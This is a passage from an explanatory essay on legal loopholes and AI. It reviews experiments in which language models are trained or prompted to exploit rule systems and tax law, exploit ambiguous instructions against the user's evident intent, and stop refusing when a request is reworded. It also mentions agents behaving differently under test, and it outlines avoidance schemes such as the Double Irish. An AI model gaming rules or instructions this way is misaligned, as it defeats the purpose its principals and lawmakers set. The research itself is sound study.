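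Generous matching also raises the scores. In a system based on an airline's ticket conditions, one single-paragraph plan matched nine of the ten real patches. It suggested "hidden city" tickets, which run through the traveller's real destination to a further city and sometimes cost less. It also advised the traveller to take only hand luggage, compare fuel surcharges and avoid linking a frequent flyer account to unusual bookings. Across the historical systems, the first successful plan alone matched 44 per cent of the patches on average.

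If someone has translated the law into computer code, a program can search it for loopholes without another model judging the results. For *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?* (2025), Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles translated a small set of corporate and tax laws by hand. Their program started with a US company that owned a patent, and could set up subsidiaries, license the patent from one to another, or transfer it. Each country brought in a fixed revenue, from $700 million in the United States to $30 million in Ireland, so every complete corporate structure earned the same from its customers, and profits differed only because of tax and set-up costs.

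The profits fell into distinct groups. Structures in the most profitable group applied each of two Dutch tax provisions about 2.9 times on average, compared with 0.2 times in the next group. A second program looked for features the profitable structures shared and found an Irish company, managed from Bermuda, that licensed the patent to a Dutch company, which licensed it to the other companies. This is the core of the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", a scheme that saved multinationals billions of dollars in tax between about 2000 and 2020.

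Fratrič and colleagues already knew the scheme and chose the laws that had made it possible, so their result doesn't show that the program would find an unknown scheme in a full tax code. They regard translating new laws into code as the main obstacle to making such tools widely available, and the language models they tried were too unreliable to do it.

### Patches and penalties

SocioHack ran 100 rounds instead of ten in five of the historical systems. The model kept finding new loopholes to the end, but its best scores mostly came early.

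| Rule system | Different loopholes found | Patches added | Round with the best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government procurement | 46 | 42 | 50 |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 |

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* concludes that finding and patching loopholes becomes a persistent contest, but its results support a milder conclusion because the later loopholes were usually worth less. In the last round, all of the model's plans failed the simulation's checks in four of the five systems. Patching slowed the model down a great deal, though the experiment can't establish whether the need for patching would ever end.

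Many of the patches banned the visible result of a plan but not the method behind it, much as a ban on 99-year leases would still allow 98-year leases. In the drug patent and credit card systems, later plans used the same method with wording adapted to the patches. An AI model wrote the patches, and a good legislative drafter might have written broader ones. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against narrow patches than against patching in general.

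Higher penalties had little effect. The researchers multiplied every penalty by up to 20, which raised the penalty for losing a social media account from 100 points to 2,000. The model took longer to find its first loophole, but its recall hardly changed. A likely reason is that a plan that stays within the rules avoids most penalties, whatever their size, as did the firm that could predict the legal limit.

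The researchers also tried to restrain the model during training. On three systems, covering insider trading, international tax and bankruptcy, the most effective method reduced average recall from 70 to 57 per cent. It did so by making the model's plans less varied, which would also make the model less useful for honest work.

### Whether models refuse or hold back

Developers train many models to refuse harmful requests, but in SocioHack refusals depended mainly on how the request was worded. When the researchers told a model to "hack this system and find a loophole", it often refused. When they asked it to earn as many points as possible under the same rules, it almost never refused, even though its plans used the same kinds of loopholes. A firm that asks a model for the lowest lawful tax bill is making the second kind of request.

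Asking the model to review its own work did not help much either, as it flagged only 37 per cent of its loopholes as exploitative. It was better at recognising plans that used openly legal or ethical language, and often missed those that relied on unclear procedures or interactions among several institutions. These are also the gaps that human reviewers are most likely to miss.

A model might exploit a loophole because it has misunderstood what the rule-maker wanted. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) tested this possibility in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*. They told models to keep as many gold rings as they could but also to comply with the user, who then asked for "some" rings. Handing over one ring arguably complies, although the user almost certainly wants more. Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, gave away a single object in 318 of 480 trials. When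 the researchers asked it separately what the user wanted, it always answered correctly, so it exploited the ambiguity despite understanding the request.

The models that exploited the word "some" handed over one object whether they had ten or 10,000, and whether the objects were cheap or expensive, whereas people tend to be more generous when little is at stake. Other models rarely exploited the word. Several that write out long chains of reasoning before answering gave away more than one object, so the ability to reason doesn't by itself make a model exploit loopholes.

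Choi and colleagues also gave the models ambiguous tax rules. Suppose a rate of 30 per cent applies to anyone who "lives in Texas and is married or has donated to charity", and everyone else pays 10 per cent. An unmarried donor in New York pays 30 per cent if donating is enough by itself, but 10 per cent if the higher rate applies only to Texans. The researchers then swapped the two rates. A model that reads the rule the same way both times pays the higher rate in one version and the lower rate in the other. The larger models tended to switch readings and pay less. Among the proprietary models, Claude-3.7-Sonnet did this most often, though far from every time.

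The tax results are harder to interpret than the ring results, because many models answered that the government would want people to pay less. Qwen-2.5-72B gave this answer about 96 per cent of the time. Some models explained that high rates discourage work and encourage avoidance, so lower rates might raise more revenue. They may have believed they were doing what the government wanted. In a card game with similarly ambiguous rules, though, the larger models correctly said that the opponent wanted them to score fewer points, but several still chose the reading that gave them more.

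### Whether the plans would work

A plan that uses a known kind of gap can still fail if it lacks a step or the model overlooked a provision. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, therefore had a tax law expert grade complete plans. They collected 36 known US tax strategies, 29 from the IRS's public register of listed transactions. The register deliberately leaves out the details, so an expert spent at least nine hours on each strategy, working out and checking the steps.

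They distinguish strategies that are "viable" from those that are "correct". A viable strategy has a reasonable basis in the law, so a taxpayer who discloses it may avoid penalties. A correct strategy would also win in court. Many strategies sold to taxpayers are viable but not correct, and the buyers hope that nobody audits them. If an audit is unlikely, a firm may find a viable strategy worth using even if it expects to lose in court.

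To test whether models could create strategies, the researchers gave them the taxpayer's circumstances, the goal and the relevant passages of law, but none of the steps. The models did not have to find those passages among thousands of pages. The expert gave full marks to any plan that would work legally and commercially, even if it differed from the known strategy. OpenAI's o1-preview got full marks on 11 of the 36 tasks, and Anthropic's claude-3.5 on seven.

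One of the successful plans from o1-preview, a model released in 2024, appears to be new. It uses a shared investment fund to give one taxpayer most of a loss and the other investors most of the matching gain. The researchers searched court decisions and IRS documents and found no earlier description of it. An expert considered the plan workable, but nobody has tested it in court, and a judge might reject it under the economic-substance doctrine.

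Models were much worse at recognising bad plans. The researchers changed one step in each of the 36 strategies so that the strategy would definitely fail, then asked newer models whether it was viable. OpenAI's o3 approved 12 of the altered plans, Google's gemini-2.5 approved 14 and Anthropic's claude-4 approved 20. On the stricter test of whether a plan was correct, all three models rejected every altered plan, but that result means little because the researchers had revised the changes until this happened. In early versions, the models had invented facts to make the plans succeed.

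This tendency to agree is a problem for anyone who relies on the models, including a firm looking for loopholes. If an AI adviser produces ten plans and approves all of them, the client still has to pay a lawyer to find the ones that work. Such an adviser may still suit a client who needs only a respectable argument to avoid penalties.

### Why the scores differ so much

The lowest scores come from *Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025). In computer security, a zero-day is a flaw defenders don't yet know about. The paper's legal example is Australia's 2017 crisis, when several members of parliament turned out to be dual citizens, whom the constitution had barred from parliament since 1901. The deputy prime minister had to resign, and the disruption lasted about 18 months.

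In Sadler and Sherburn's experiment, lawyers planted flaws in real legislation on subjects such as food safety, privacy and copyright. In one case, they slightly narrowed some definitions, so that conduct any reader would expect to be illegal fell outside the law. The researchers then asked six models to review the altered text as if they worked for the office that drafts Australia's laws. The best model, gemini-2.5-pro, found the planted flaw 10 per cent of the time. With a margin of error of 13.5 percentage points, its true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 23 per cent.

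| Experiment | What counts as success | Attempts | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* | Using a gap that a real patch later closed | 60 per rule system, with feedback | 61% of patches |
| Blair-Stanek and colleagues | A complete plan that an expert considers workable | 1 per task | 31% of tasks |
| Sadler and Sherburn | Finding the one flaw that a lawyer planted | 1 at a time, averaged over repeated runs | 10% of attempts |

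The scores fall as the test becomes stricter. A SocioHack plan only has to use the right kind of gap, while a tax plan has to work in every detail. In the Australian test, a model that found a real flaw other than the planted one got no credit. The planted flaws were also new, so the model couldn't have read about them. Newspapers and law reviews, by contrast, had discussed many of SocioHack's historical loopholes for years.

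A model is also more likely to find a flaw if it makes more attempts. If it finds the flaw in 10 per cent of attempts and each attempt is independent, it has an 88 per cent chance of finding it at least once in 20 attempts. The real figure is probably lower, because a model that misses a flaw once tends to miss it again. The firm would also have to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones.

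AI graders did well when they only had to check whether an answer described the same loophole as a known one, but experts are still needed to judge whether a new loophole would work. SocioHack's grader agreed with the human verdict on 93 of 100 pairs of plans and patches, while two human annotators agreed with each other on 83. The Australian grader agreed with lawyers on all 25 answers in its test. But when Blair-Stanek and colleagues asked models to grade whole tax plans, the three leading models' grades had correlations of only 0.30 to 0.48 with the expert's, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relationship.

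SocioHack uses one model, Gemini-3-flash, to turn plans into actions, score them, write the patches and judge the matches, so a misinterpretation at one stage could go unnoticed at the next. Human reviewers checked the model's interpretations of the plans and accepted about 90 per cent of them. The researchers also asked Qwen3 to guess which of two plans would score higher, and it was right only 54 per cent of the time. This suggests that Qwen3 had found gaps in the rules and had not merely learned which plans the simulator scored highly.

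A simulation also leaves out most of what happens after someone finds a loophole. SocioHack has no tax inspector who changes tactics, no judge who dislikes the result and no client who must pay fees and carry out the transaction. SocioHack presents its results as evidence of how models come to exploit rules, and does not estimate the economic damage. None of these experiments compared a rule with a standard for the same conduct, so they can show that models can find gaps in written rules, but not that a standard would have done better.

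The scores are also minimums, because newer models have long surpassed the ones in these experiments. The two models that wrote the tax plans date from June and September 2024, and the Australian test used models from the first half of 2025. A score of 10 per cent from one of those models does not show that a legislature is safe now.

### Testing bills before enactment

Legislatures can run the same searches before firms do. Two of the 36 tax strategies came from drafting mistakes in the 2017 US tax bill, which a search before the vote might have caught. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* proposes using reinforcement learning to test laws for such flaws, with human experts checking the findings. Fratrič and colleagues want public bodies to test every new law and publish the results, so that citizens can judge the law too.

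Checking the results would take a lot of time. Suppose a tool produces 100 plans for exploiting a tax bill and 31 of them work, about the success rate of o1-preview. If an expert needs nine hours to check each plan, as in the tax study, checking them all would take 900 hours and, at $1,000 an hour, cost $900,000. That is little compared with the revenue at stake in a major tax bill, but one lawyer working full time would need more than 22 weeks, and legislatures often change bills in the last days before a vote. A reliable AI grader could shorten the list, but one that approves more than half of the plans built to fail would not shorten it much.

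A firm has an easier task than the legislature because it needs only one plan that works, while the legislature would like to find them all. A legislature that found and closed 61 per cent of the gaps in a bill would leave 39 per cent open to firms, which have years to search and better models each year. It could search again after enactment whenever a stronger model appears, but some firms may already be using the gaps by then.

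Researchers also disagree about publishing the results. Blair-Stanek and colleagues gave all 36 strategies to IRS researchers but released only five to the public, partly to keep the rest away from people who want AI to design tax schemes. Publishing a gap in a bill does little harm if the legislature closes it before the vote. But if the gap also exists in laws already in force, or the legislature decides to leave it open, every firm can learn about it from the publication. If the gap is kept secret, though, voters can't object to it.

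A search can also lead lawmakers to ban too much. Fratrič and colleagues warn that their program's results come from a limited sample of corporate structures under one interpretation of the law. They recommend restricting only the most serious schemes and tolerating some minor avoidance, because banning everything that looks suspicious would also catch companies with ordinary reasons for their structure.

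### AI that respects the purpose of the law

The other proposal is to build AI that won't use the loopholes it finds. Kolt and colleagues survey this work, which they call "legal alignment," and describe three approaches. Developers can make a system obey the content of the law, teach it to interpret instructions as lawyers and judges interpret statutes, or borrow legal structures such as the duties an agent owes a client. Kolt and colleagues regard obedience to the law as a minimum that other safeguards should supplement.

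The law-following AI that O'Keefe and colleagues proposed takes the first approach and would prevent only evasion. To prevent avoidance, a system would have to look beyond the wording, and the result would depend on how its developer taught it to interpret laws. Kolt and colleagues list several options, including textualism, which follows the words of a law, and purposivism, which follows its aims. If a country taxed sales but not leases, a textualist system would recommend the 99-year lease, while a purposivist one might treat the lease as a sale.

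Applying existing legal duties to AI systems could make avoidance more common. One proposal would give them a duty of loyalty, like a trustee's, to act strictly in the user's interests while avoiding wrongdoing. Using a loophole to save tax is lawful and in the user's interests, so a system with this duty would have a reason to look for loopholes.

The experiments with ambiguous instructions give more reason for doubt. Llama-3.1-70B identified what the user wanted but still handed over a single ring, so a system can identify a purpose without acting on it. The tax questions revealed the opposite problem. A system that acted on its interpretation of tax law's purpose would use every loophole it found if it inferred that the government wanted people to pay less. Like a machine that issues microdirectives, it would also have to distinguish the proper use of a tax relief from its abuse.

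Developers would struggle to check whether they had succeeded. Kolt reports that telling an AI agent to comply with the relevant law sometimes improves its behaviour. But a very capable agent might avoid obvious violations while committing others that people can't easily detect, and current agents often recognise tests and behave differently during them. Testing whether an agent respects a law's purpose is harder still, because the people who write the test must first agree on what that purpose is.

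Firms that want loopholes can also choose a different AI system. All the models that SocioHack trained to exploit rules were open models, which anyone can download and modify. If a government required the large AI companies to make their products respect the purpose of tax law, small businesses that rely on those products would probably avoid less tax. But a multinational could train its own copy of an open model with the same goal SocioHack used, which was to get the highest score the rules allow.

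## Experiments on how people and AI models apply the law

A loophole is of little use unless the people who apply the law accept it. A firm's advisers and auditors first judge whether a plan complies, and a court may judge it later. Researchers have studied both stages by giving professionals invented cases, and have recently given some of the invented court cases to AI models too.

### Tax advisers and auditors

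Tax advisers tend to read a vague standard in their client's favour, and a precise one doesn't necessarily make them less aggressive. In 1995 Cuccia, Hackenbrack and Nelson ran two experiments with tax practitioners on the threshold for disclosing a doubtful position. When the threshold was loosely worded, the practitioners interpreted the wording generously. When it was a stricter numerical threshold, they interpreted the evidence generously instead, and their decisions were just as aggressive.

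An adviser who thinks a deduction has a 25 per cent chance of surviving a challenge can call that chance "reasonable" if that is all the law requires. If the law requires one chance in three, the adviser can reread the precedents and raise the estimate to 35 per cent. *Behavioral Evidence on the Effects of Principles- and Rules-Based Standards* (Nelson, 2002) describes another experiment, in which experienced tax preparers were more likely to rely on a poorly matching precedent when it helped the client. An AI that can produce dozens of precedents on request would make this easier.

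Precise wording helps auditors more, at least against clients who haven't planned for it. Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley (2002) surveyed 253 audit managers and partners, who described 515 attempts by clients to manage their earnings, that is, to bias the reported figures to suit management. Accountants call all their official requirements "standards", but lawyers would call one a rule if it sets a number or expressly allows or forbids a treatment. The survey recorded whether the client had "structured" the transaction, by changing a contract or its timing, or had only made a convenient estimate. The table shows how often the auditor made the client correct the accounts.

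| | Not structured | Structured | All attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague standard | 39% (115 of 292) | 33% (7 of 21) | 39% (122 of 313) |
| Precise rule | 62% (97 of 156) | 15% (7 of 46) | 51% (104 of 202) |

Rules did better overall because most clients had not structured their transactions. Auditors often said these clients seemed unaware of the relevant rule, which would never be true of an actor that searches for loopholes. If the same share of clients structured transactions under rules as under standards, rules would lose their advantage once that share passed 56 per cent. In the survey, the share was 23 per cent under precise rules. If every client structured transactions, auditors would stop 15 per cent of attempts under a rule and 33 per cent under a standard, although the second figure comes from only 21 attempts and the difference could be due to chance. The auditors couldn't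 describe attempts they had never noticed, which probably include the best-planned ones.

The auditors were usually reluctant to argue "substance over form" once a client had met a precise test, even when the text warned that the test did not apply in all circumstances. Weisbach's backstop depends on officials and judges being willing to make this argument. Under vague standards, auditors let 61 per cent of the unstructured attempts through, often because the question was subjective and they couldn't prove the client wrong.

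### Finance officers and the 75 per cent lease

Several experiments have used an old accounting rule on leases. A US company that leased equipment for at least 75 per cent of its useful life had to show the lease on its balance sheet as an asset and a debt. The international standard required the same when the lease covered the "major part" of that life. Under the US rule, a company could keep the debt off its balance sheet by signing a lease for 74 per cent of the equipment's life. After the rule appeared in 1976, companies that had relied heavily on balance-sheet leases reported far fewer of them and more leases that stayed off the balance sheet.

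In *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011) ran two experiments in which chief financial officers decided how to report a lease. Under the vaguer standard, the officers were less likely to report aggressively by keeping the lease off the balance sheet. They also agreed with one another more, the opposite of what defenders of rules would expect. A strong audit committee (the directors who oversee the accounts) made them less aggressive only under the precise rule. Lim and Cheng (2016), in *How Principles-Based Accounting Standards Impact Litigation*, put the number of executives at nearly 100 and attribute their caution under the vaguer standard to fear that regulators and courts would second-guess them.

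That caution depends on what the executives stand to gain. In *Standard Precision and Aggressive Financial Reporting*, Hunter, Rose and colleagues partly repeated the study with 135 experienced finance staff from the United States and Bangladesh. The imaginary company in their study was about to fall just short of analysts' profit forecasts, and keeping a lease off the balance sheet would close the gap. The lease ran for seven years, with an option for an eighth, and the participants had to judge whether the option was cheap enough for the extra year to count. They then gave their decision on a scale from 1 (certainly off the balance sheet) to 10 (certainly on it).

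| Executives' shares | Vague standard | Precise rule |
|---|---|---|
| Can be sold at any time | 6.93 | 5.60 |
| Locked for five years | 5.09 | 6.39 |

As in the earlier study, the vague standard produced the more cautious accounts when executives could sell their shares at once, but the order reversed when the shares were locked. Individual answers typically differed from the average by about three points, so neither gap is large, but the reversal was statistically significant. Hunter and colleagues suggest that participants with long-term incentives worried less about regulators and felt freer to use the flexibility of the vague wording. If so, a standard that works by making people fear an objection would do little to restrain a firm that has good reason to expect none.

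The vague standard may also have been stricter. Participants who worked with it thought "major part" meant about 63 per cent on average, well below the 75 per cent in the rule. The results held when Hunter and colleagues allowed for this difference, but it shows how hard it is to change a law's form without changing its content.

These experiments probably understate the weakness of the rule, because nobody could rewrite the lease to last 74 per cent of the equipment's life. They may also overstate the strength of the standard. Participants read that executives held shares, but the participants' own pay did not depend on the answer, and no regulator was going to question it. Data from real companies are mixed. *The standard-setters' toolkit* covers retail and transport companies in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, including the period when some of these countries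 switched to international standards. Requiring companies to apply a principle did not materially increase the number of leases on their balance sheets, and neither did leaving out the numerical test. However, Collins, Pasewark and Riley (2012), whose work Lim and Cheng review, compared large multinationals and found more aggressive lease accounting under the US rules.

Executives who fear how a court would apply a vague standard may be mistaken. Lim and Cheng describe an experiment in which mock juries considered an auditor who had accepted aggressive accounts. Most juries found against the auditor when the accounts broke a precise rule, but in the auditor's favour when the same accounts fell under a vague standard. A firm that knew this would have less reason to stay well within a vague standard.

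Nelson concludes that regulators who want cautious accounts should use standards too vague to offer a safe harbour and enforce them vigorously. The lease and jury experiments support the advice on enforcement at least as strongly as the advice on vagueness.

### Human judges and AI judges

Judges don't always follow the law, even when they say they have. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 31 US federal judges an appeal modelled on the case of Momčilo Perišić, a Yugoslav army chief whom a UN tribunal had convicted of aiding war crimes. The appeal turned on whether the prosecution had to prove that the defendant "specifically directed" the aid towards the crimes. Half of the judges received a precedent that required this proof, and the other half received one that didn't. The judges also read about a defendant who either regretted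 the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse.

The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, but the rates at which they upheld the two men's convictions differed by 45 per cent. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and never mentioned the defendant's character.

In *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026), the law professor Eric Posner and the researcher Shivam Saran gave the same appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character, much as law students had done in a later version of the experiment. In an earlier version of the paper, they report that telling the model to behave more like a human judge did not work. Posner suggests that a model learns the "official story" of law from published opinions, in which judges present their decisions as the result of precedent.

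A war crimes appeal is an unusual case, so Posner and Saran next used a car accident case. Klerman and Spamann (2024) had asked 61 federal judges which state's law should apply to a passenger's claim against the driver. The passenger had suffered $750,000 of harm such as pain, for which Kansas allows at most $250,000 and Nebraska has no limit. Judges sitting in Wyoming had to apply a rule, which required the law of the state where the accident happened. Judges sitting in South Dakota had to apply a standard, which required the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The materials indicated that this was the state where the driver and passenger both lived, which was never the state of the accident.

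The judges followed the law about 77 per cent of the time under the rule and less than half the time under the standard. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran 2026) gives the overall figure as 52 per cent. If the two groups were about equal in size, the figure for the standard was roughly 27 per cent, and around three-quarters of the judges in each group chose the law of the state where the accident happened. *Law Matters Less Than We Thought* (Spamann and Klerman 2023) confirms that judges who were supposed to apply the standard tended to decide by the old rule.

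GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave the legally correct answer every time, under both the rule and the standard. Only some older models without step-by-step reasoning did worse than the judges, and not by much. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges favoured the more sympathetic party.

The comparison between rule and standard is weaker than the one between people and machines. The two states' laws differ in content as well as in form, so the judges may have found the place of the accident the more natural choice. The eight versions of the case also averaged fewer than eight judges each. Posner and Saran add that a judge who departs from the expected answer under a standard may be using the discretion it gives, so some of the "errors" may not be errors.

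*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compares how people and AI models decide cases in which following a rule seems unjust. Its six experiments collected about 50,000 decisions from laypeople, lawyers, judges, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. People balanced the rule against justice. Models told to follow the law largely ignored justice, and models told to decide by justice disregarded the law. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents made little difference. Asking the models to predict what a judge would do made them somewhat less rigid, but still far more rigid than people. The models' answers also varied much less than people's.

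Other research suggests that this consistency is fragile. *Silicon Formalism* reviews work by the law professor Jonathan Choi, who found that models' legal judgments are highly sensitive to the phrasing of the prompt and that different models often disagree. In another study it reviews, GPT-4o, Claude-3.5 and Gemini-1.5 had to say which side should win invented disputes. Some models gave inconsistent answers to the same question in up to half of the cases, even with the randomness setting at zero.

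A model with low variation can still be sensitive to wording. It might answer one version of a question the same way a thousand times and a slightly different version the other way. Choi also points out that repeated answers from one model lack the real variation of a sample of people, so tens of thousands of decisions from three models are much weaker evidence than the same number from different people would be. Newer models are probably less sensitive to wording, since Posner and Saran got largely the same results when they changed the prompts, and the unstable models all date from 2024. If any sensitivity remains, an actor searching for loopholes could exploit it by rewording its argument. An opponent in court could do the same, but a firm that seeks a ruling from a tax authority's program has no opponent.

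Invented cases also leave out much of what restrains a judge. The judges in the accident case had 50 minutes, and nobody would appeal, criticise the opinion or lose any money. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports Posner's point that real courts work within hierarchies and respond to political and social pressure. A judge might take more care over the law if a higher court could reverse the decision, or might try harder to stop a tax scheme that would cost the public a billion dollars. An experiment without these pressures can't show which effect is stronger.

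### Whether literal judges would turn standards into rules

A standard stops loopholes only if whoever applies it considers the substance of a transaction and not just its form. A standard against disguised sales would have no effect if a judge treated a 99-year lease as a lease because the contract used that word. AI judges that follow the law as strictly as GPT-5 did might therefore apply standards as if they were rules.

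Korobkin's account of how a standard becomes a rule shows one way this could happen. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California*, a court listed six features that help show whether a contract clause excusing negligence violates public policy. The list remains a standard because the court did not say how much weight to give each feature. If one model decided every such case and always gave the features the same weights, the list would work as a rule, and a firm could draft a clause that fell just short of a violation.

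However, following the law strictly is different from taking paperwork at face value. The experiments with sympathetic defendants tested whether a judge ignores facts that the law treats as irrelevant. An economic-substance test makes a transaction's substance relevant, so a judge who follows the law strictly has to examine it. Katz and Zamir's models seem to have pursued whichever aim the researchers named. A model told to apply a purpose test might apply it more firmly than the auditors who wouldn't argue substance over form, if it could infer the purpose from evidence the firm had prepared.

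The risk is greater when the law contains only a precise rule. A human judge may stretch the wording to stop an outrageous scheme, as the Dutch Supreme Court did in 1921 when it treated electricity as something a person could steal. The models in these experiments would more likely have acquitted the defendant, as the German court did. Legislatures that introduced AI judges would need to add anti-avoidance standards to statutes that now rely on human judges to improvise them.

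None of these experiments tested an anti-avoidance standard directly. A useful test would give models pairs of transactions with the same economic result but different paperwork, and check whether the paperwork changed the decision. Some pairs would fall under a rule alone and others under a rule backed by an anti-avoidance standard. The test would also have to let one side revise its documents after each loss, as an actor searching for loopholes would. Human judges should take the same test, since most of the judges in the South Dakota version apparently applied a rule that the state had abandoned.

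A standard would become more like a rule for any firm that could consult the AI judge's model beforehand, even if paperwork never misled that model. Firms can't consult human judges this way, but Posner would keep people in charge of close cases for a different reason: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

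## Court cases on economic substance and business purpose

Human judges have applied standards of this kind to tax schemes for about ninety years. The leading American case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935). Evelyn Gregory owned all the shares of United Mortgage, which held 1,000 shares in another company, Monitor Securities. She wanted to sell the Monitor shares and keep the money. If United Mortgage had transferred them directly to her, she would have owed tax on their full value as a dividend.

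US law let a company move assets into a new company and give the new company's shares to its own shareholders tax-free. The statute called this a "reorganization". According to LexPlug's *Gregory v. Helvering*, Gregory created the Averill Corporation on 18 September 1928. Three days later United Mortgage transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, which issued all its own shares to her. Within days she dissolved Averill, took the Monitor shares and sold them for about $133,000. She reported only a capital gain of about $76,000, which was taxed at a lower rate.

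Every step of Gregory's reorganization fitted the words of the statute, and the Board of Tax Appeals ruled in her favour, as Freeman Law's *Gregory v. Helvering* recounts. The higher courts ruled against her, but not because of her motive. The appeals court, quoted in *Tax Planning in the Economic Substance Era* (2023), said that "an elaborate scheme to get rid of income taxes" would not matter if the statute was meant to allow it. The Supreme Court held that this was not the kind of reorganization Congress had in mind, because Averill never did any business and was never meant to.

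Britain's House of Lords reached the opposite result a few months later in the Duke of Westminster's case, reported in 1936. The Duke could not deduct his gardener's wages from his taxable income, but he could deduct yearly sums promised by deed. So he signed a deed promising the gardener regular payments for seven years, and a letter explained that the gardener would in practice claim only the rest of his usual pay as wages. The tax authority argued that the payments were really wages. Four of the five judges sided with the Duke, because the deed bound him to pay even if the gardener left.

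The House of Lords changed its approach in *Ramsay* (1981). A farming company had made a taxable gain of about £188,000 and bought a ready-made scheme to produce a matching loss. It lent two equal sums to a company it had just acquired, both at 11 per cent interest, then cut the rate on one loan to zero and raised the rate on the other to 22 per cent. The 22 per cent loan rose in value, and the farming company sold it at a profit it claimed was tax-exempt. Its shares in the borrowing company fell in value by a similar amount, which it claimed as a deductible loss. A finance house supplied the money and got it back within days. Apart from fees, the farming company had lost nothing. The judges held that they could look at the whole series of steps, in which the profit and the loss cancelled out.

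Planners responded by making their schemes slightly uncertain, so that nobody could call the outcome fixed in advance. In *Scottish Provident* (2004), the parties chose the prices of two options so that the scheme had a small but real chance of failing. The House of Lords ignored that chance because the parties had planned on the scheme working. An AI could set such a risk more precisely, but the court's objection would be the same.

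### What the US statute requires

American judges developed *Gregory* into the economic substance doctrine, and Congress wrote the doctrine into section 7701(o) of the tax code through the *Health Care and Education Reconciliation Act of 2010*. Where the doctrine is "relevant", a transaction must change the taxpayer's economic position in a meaningful way apart from federal income tax effects, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose for it apart from those effects. Some appeals courts had previously required only one of the two.

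Taxpayers often try to pass the economic substance test by showing that they expected a profit before tax. *Economics & Economic Substance* (O'Reilly, 2010) reviews decades of argument about this method. The law professor Alvin Warren accepted any positive profit as the threshold because it was simple, though he conceded it was arbitrary. The tax lawyer David Hariton pointed out that a firm can meet such a threshold by adding an unrelated investment to the scheme.

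Suppose a plan saves a firm 50 million in tax, costs 5 million in fees and earns nothing. If the firm also invests 200 million of its own cash for a year in safe government bonds at 4 per cent and counts the 8 million of interest as part of the plan, the plan shows a profit of 3 million before tax. A court that required only some profit might accept it.

Under the 2010 Act, the profit after fees counts only if its present value is substantial relative to that of the tax benefit. If the profit and the tax saving arrive in the same year, the ratio is 3 million to 50 million, or 6 per cent. Congress did not set a minimum percentage, but few judges would call 6 per cent substantial. The firm could buy more bonds to increase the profit.

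| Bonds bought | Interest | Profit after fees | Profit as a share of the tax saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 8 million | 3 million | 6% |
| 500 million | 20 million | 15 million | 30% |
| 1,375 million | 55 million | 50 million | 100% |

A firm with enough spare cash can therefore reach any ratio, unless the court looks at how the bonds relate to the plan. The firm could have bought the same bonds without the plan, which by itself loses 5 million. Borrowing the money wouldn't help, because at 5 per cent interest, 1,375 million of loans would cost 68.75 million, and the firm would lose 18.75 million before tax.

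Hariton proposed instead that courts require the firm to take a risk that it would not otherwise run and that is significant compared with the tax benefit. Suppose the plan makes the firm invest 100 million in a new business that is equally likely to return 160 million or 70 million. After fees, the expected profit is 10 million, a fifth of the tax saving, and the firm could lose 35 million. The investment would really change the firm's position, but a judge would still have to decide whether a fifth is substantial.

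The firm could then pass the risk to a bank, which would pay it a fixed 114 million in return for whatever the business brings in. The court would learn this only if it also saw the bank contract. An AI could split that contract into small pieces and spread them among subsidiaries, so officials would need the whole group's records to apply the test properly.

The result can also depend on whether foreign tax counts as a cost. In one of O'Reilly's examples, a company buys foreign shares for $1 million, collects a $100,000 dividend and resells the shares for $915,000. The foreign country keeps $15,000 of the dividend as tax. The company's profit before tax is $15,000 if the foreign tax is not a cost, and zero if it is. Either way, the company gains $9,900 after tax. Congress left this question to the Treasury, telling it to write regulations that treat foreign taxes as expenses "in appropriate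 cases".

The penalty for failing the test is 20 per cent of the unpaid tax, or 40 per cent if the taxpayer did not disclose the relevant facts with the return. It does not allow the defence of reasonable cause available against other tax penalties, which taxpayers often support with a lawyer's opinion. The lack of this defence matters more now that an AI can write a respectable opinion for almost any plan.

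The penalty may still be too low to deter. If the firm in the example discloses its plan and loses, it pays the 50 million it owed plus a penalty of 10 million, on top of the 5 million it has already spent on fees. Ignoring interest, the plan makes money on average unless the chance of losing is above 75 per cent. Without disclosure, the threshold is 64 per cent. A firm that puts its chance of losing at 50 per cent without disclosure does better by disclosing only if that would raise the chance to no more than about 58 per cent.

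### Liberty Global and the word "relevant"

Congress did not define when the economic substance doctrine is "relevant", but told courts to decide this as if the 2010 Act had never been passed. The doctrine needs some limit because Congress often wants people to do things that lose money before tax. A clean energy credit, for example, exists to attract investment that would not otherwise be profitable.

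The Tenth Circuit took up the dispute over this limit in *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States* (2026). Liberty Global, an American telecommunications company with a British parent, owned most of the Belgian company Telenet through a subsidiary. The 2017 tax law taxed US owners on many of their foreign companies' profits each year, but only if they still owned the company on the last day of its tax year. The same law let US companies receive certain foreign dividends tax-free, and Liberty Global's tax staff saw a gap between the two provisions.

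Their plan, "Project Soy", went through sixteen versions. Its four steps took four days in December 2018. In the first three, transactions within the group created $4.8 billion of paper profits in the Belgian company. Liberty Global then sold its stake to the British parent before the end of the year, so that it owed no tax on those profits. The paper profits also let it treat its $2.4 billion gain on the sale as a tax-free dividend.

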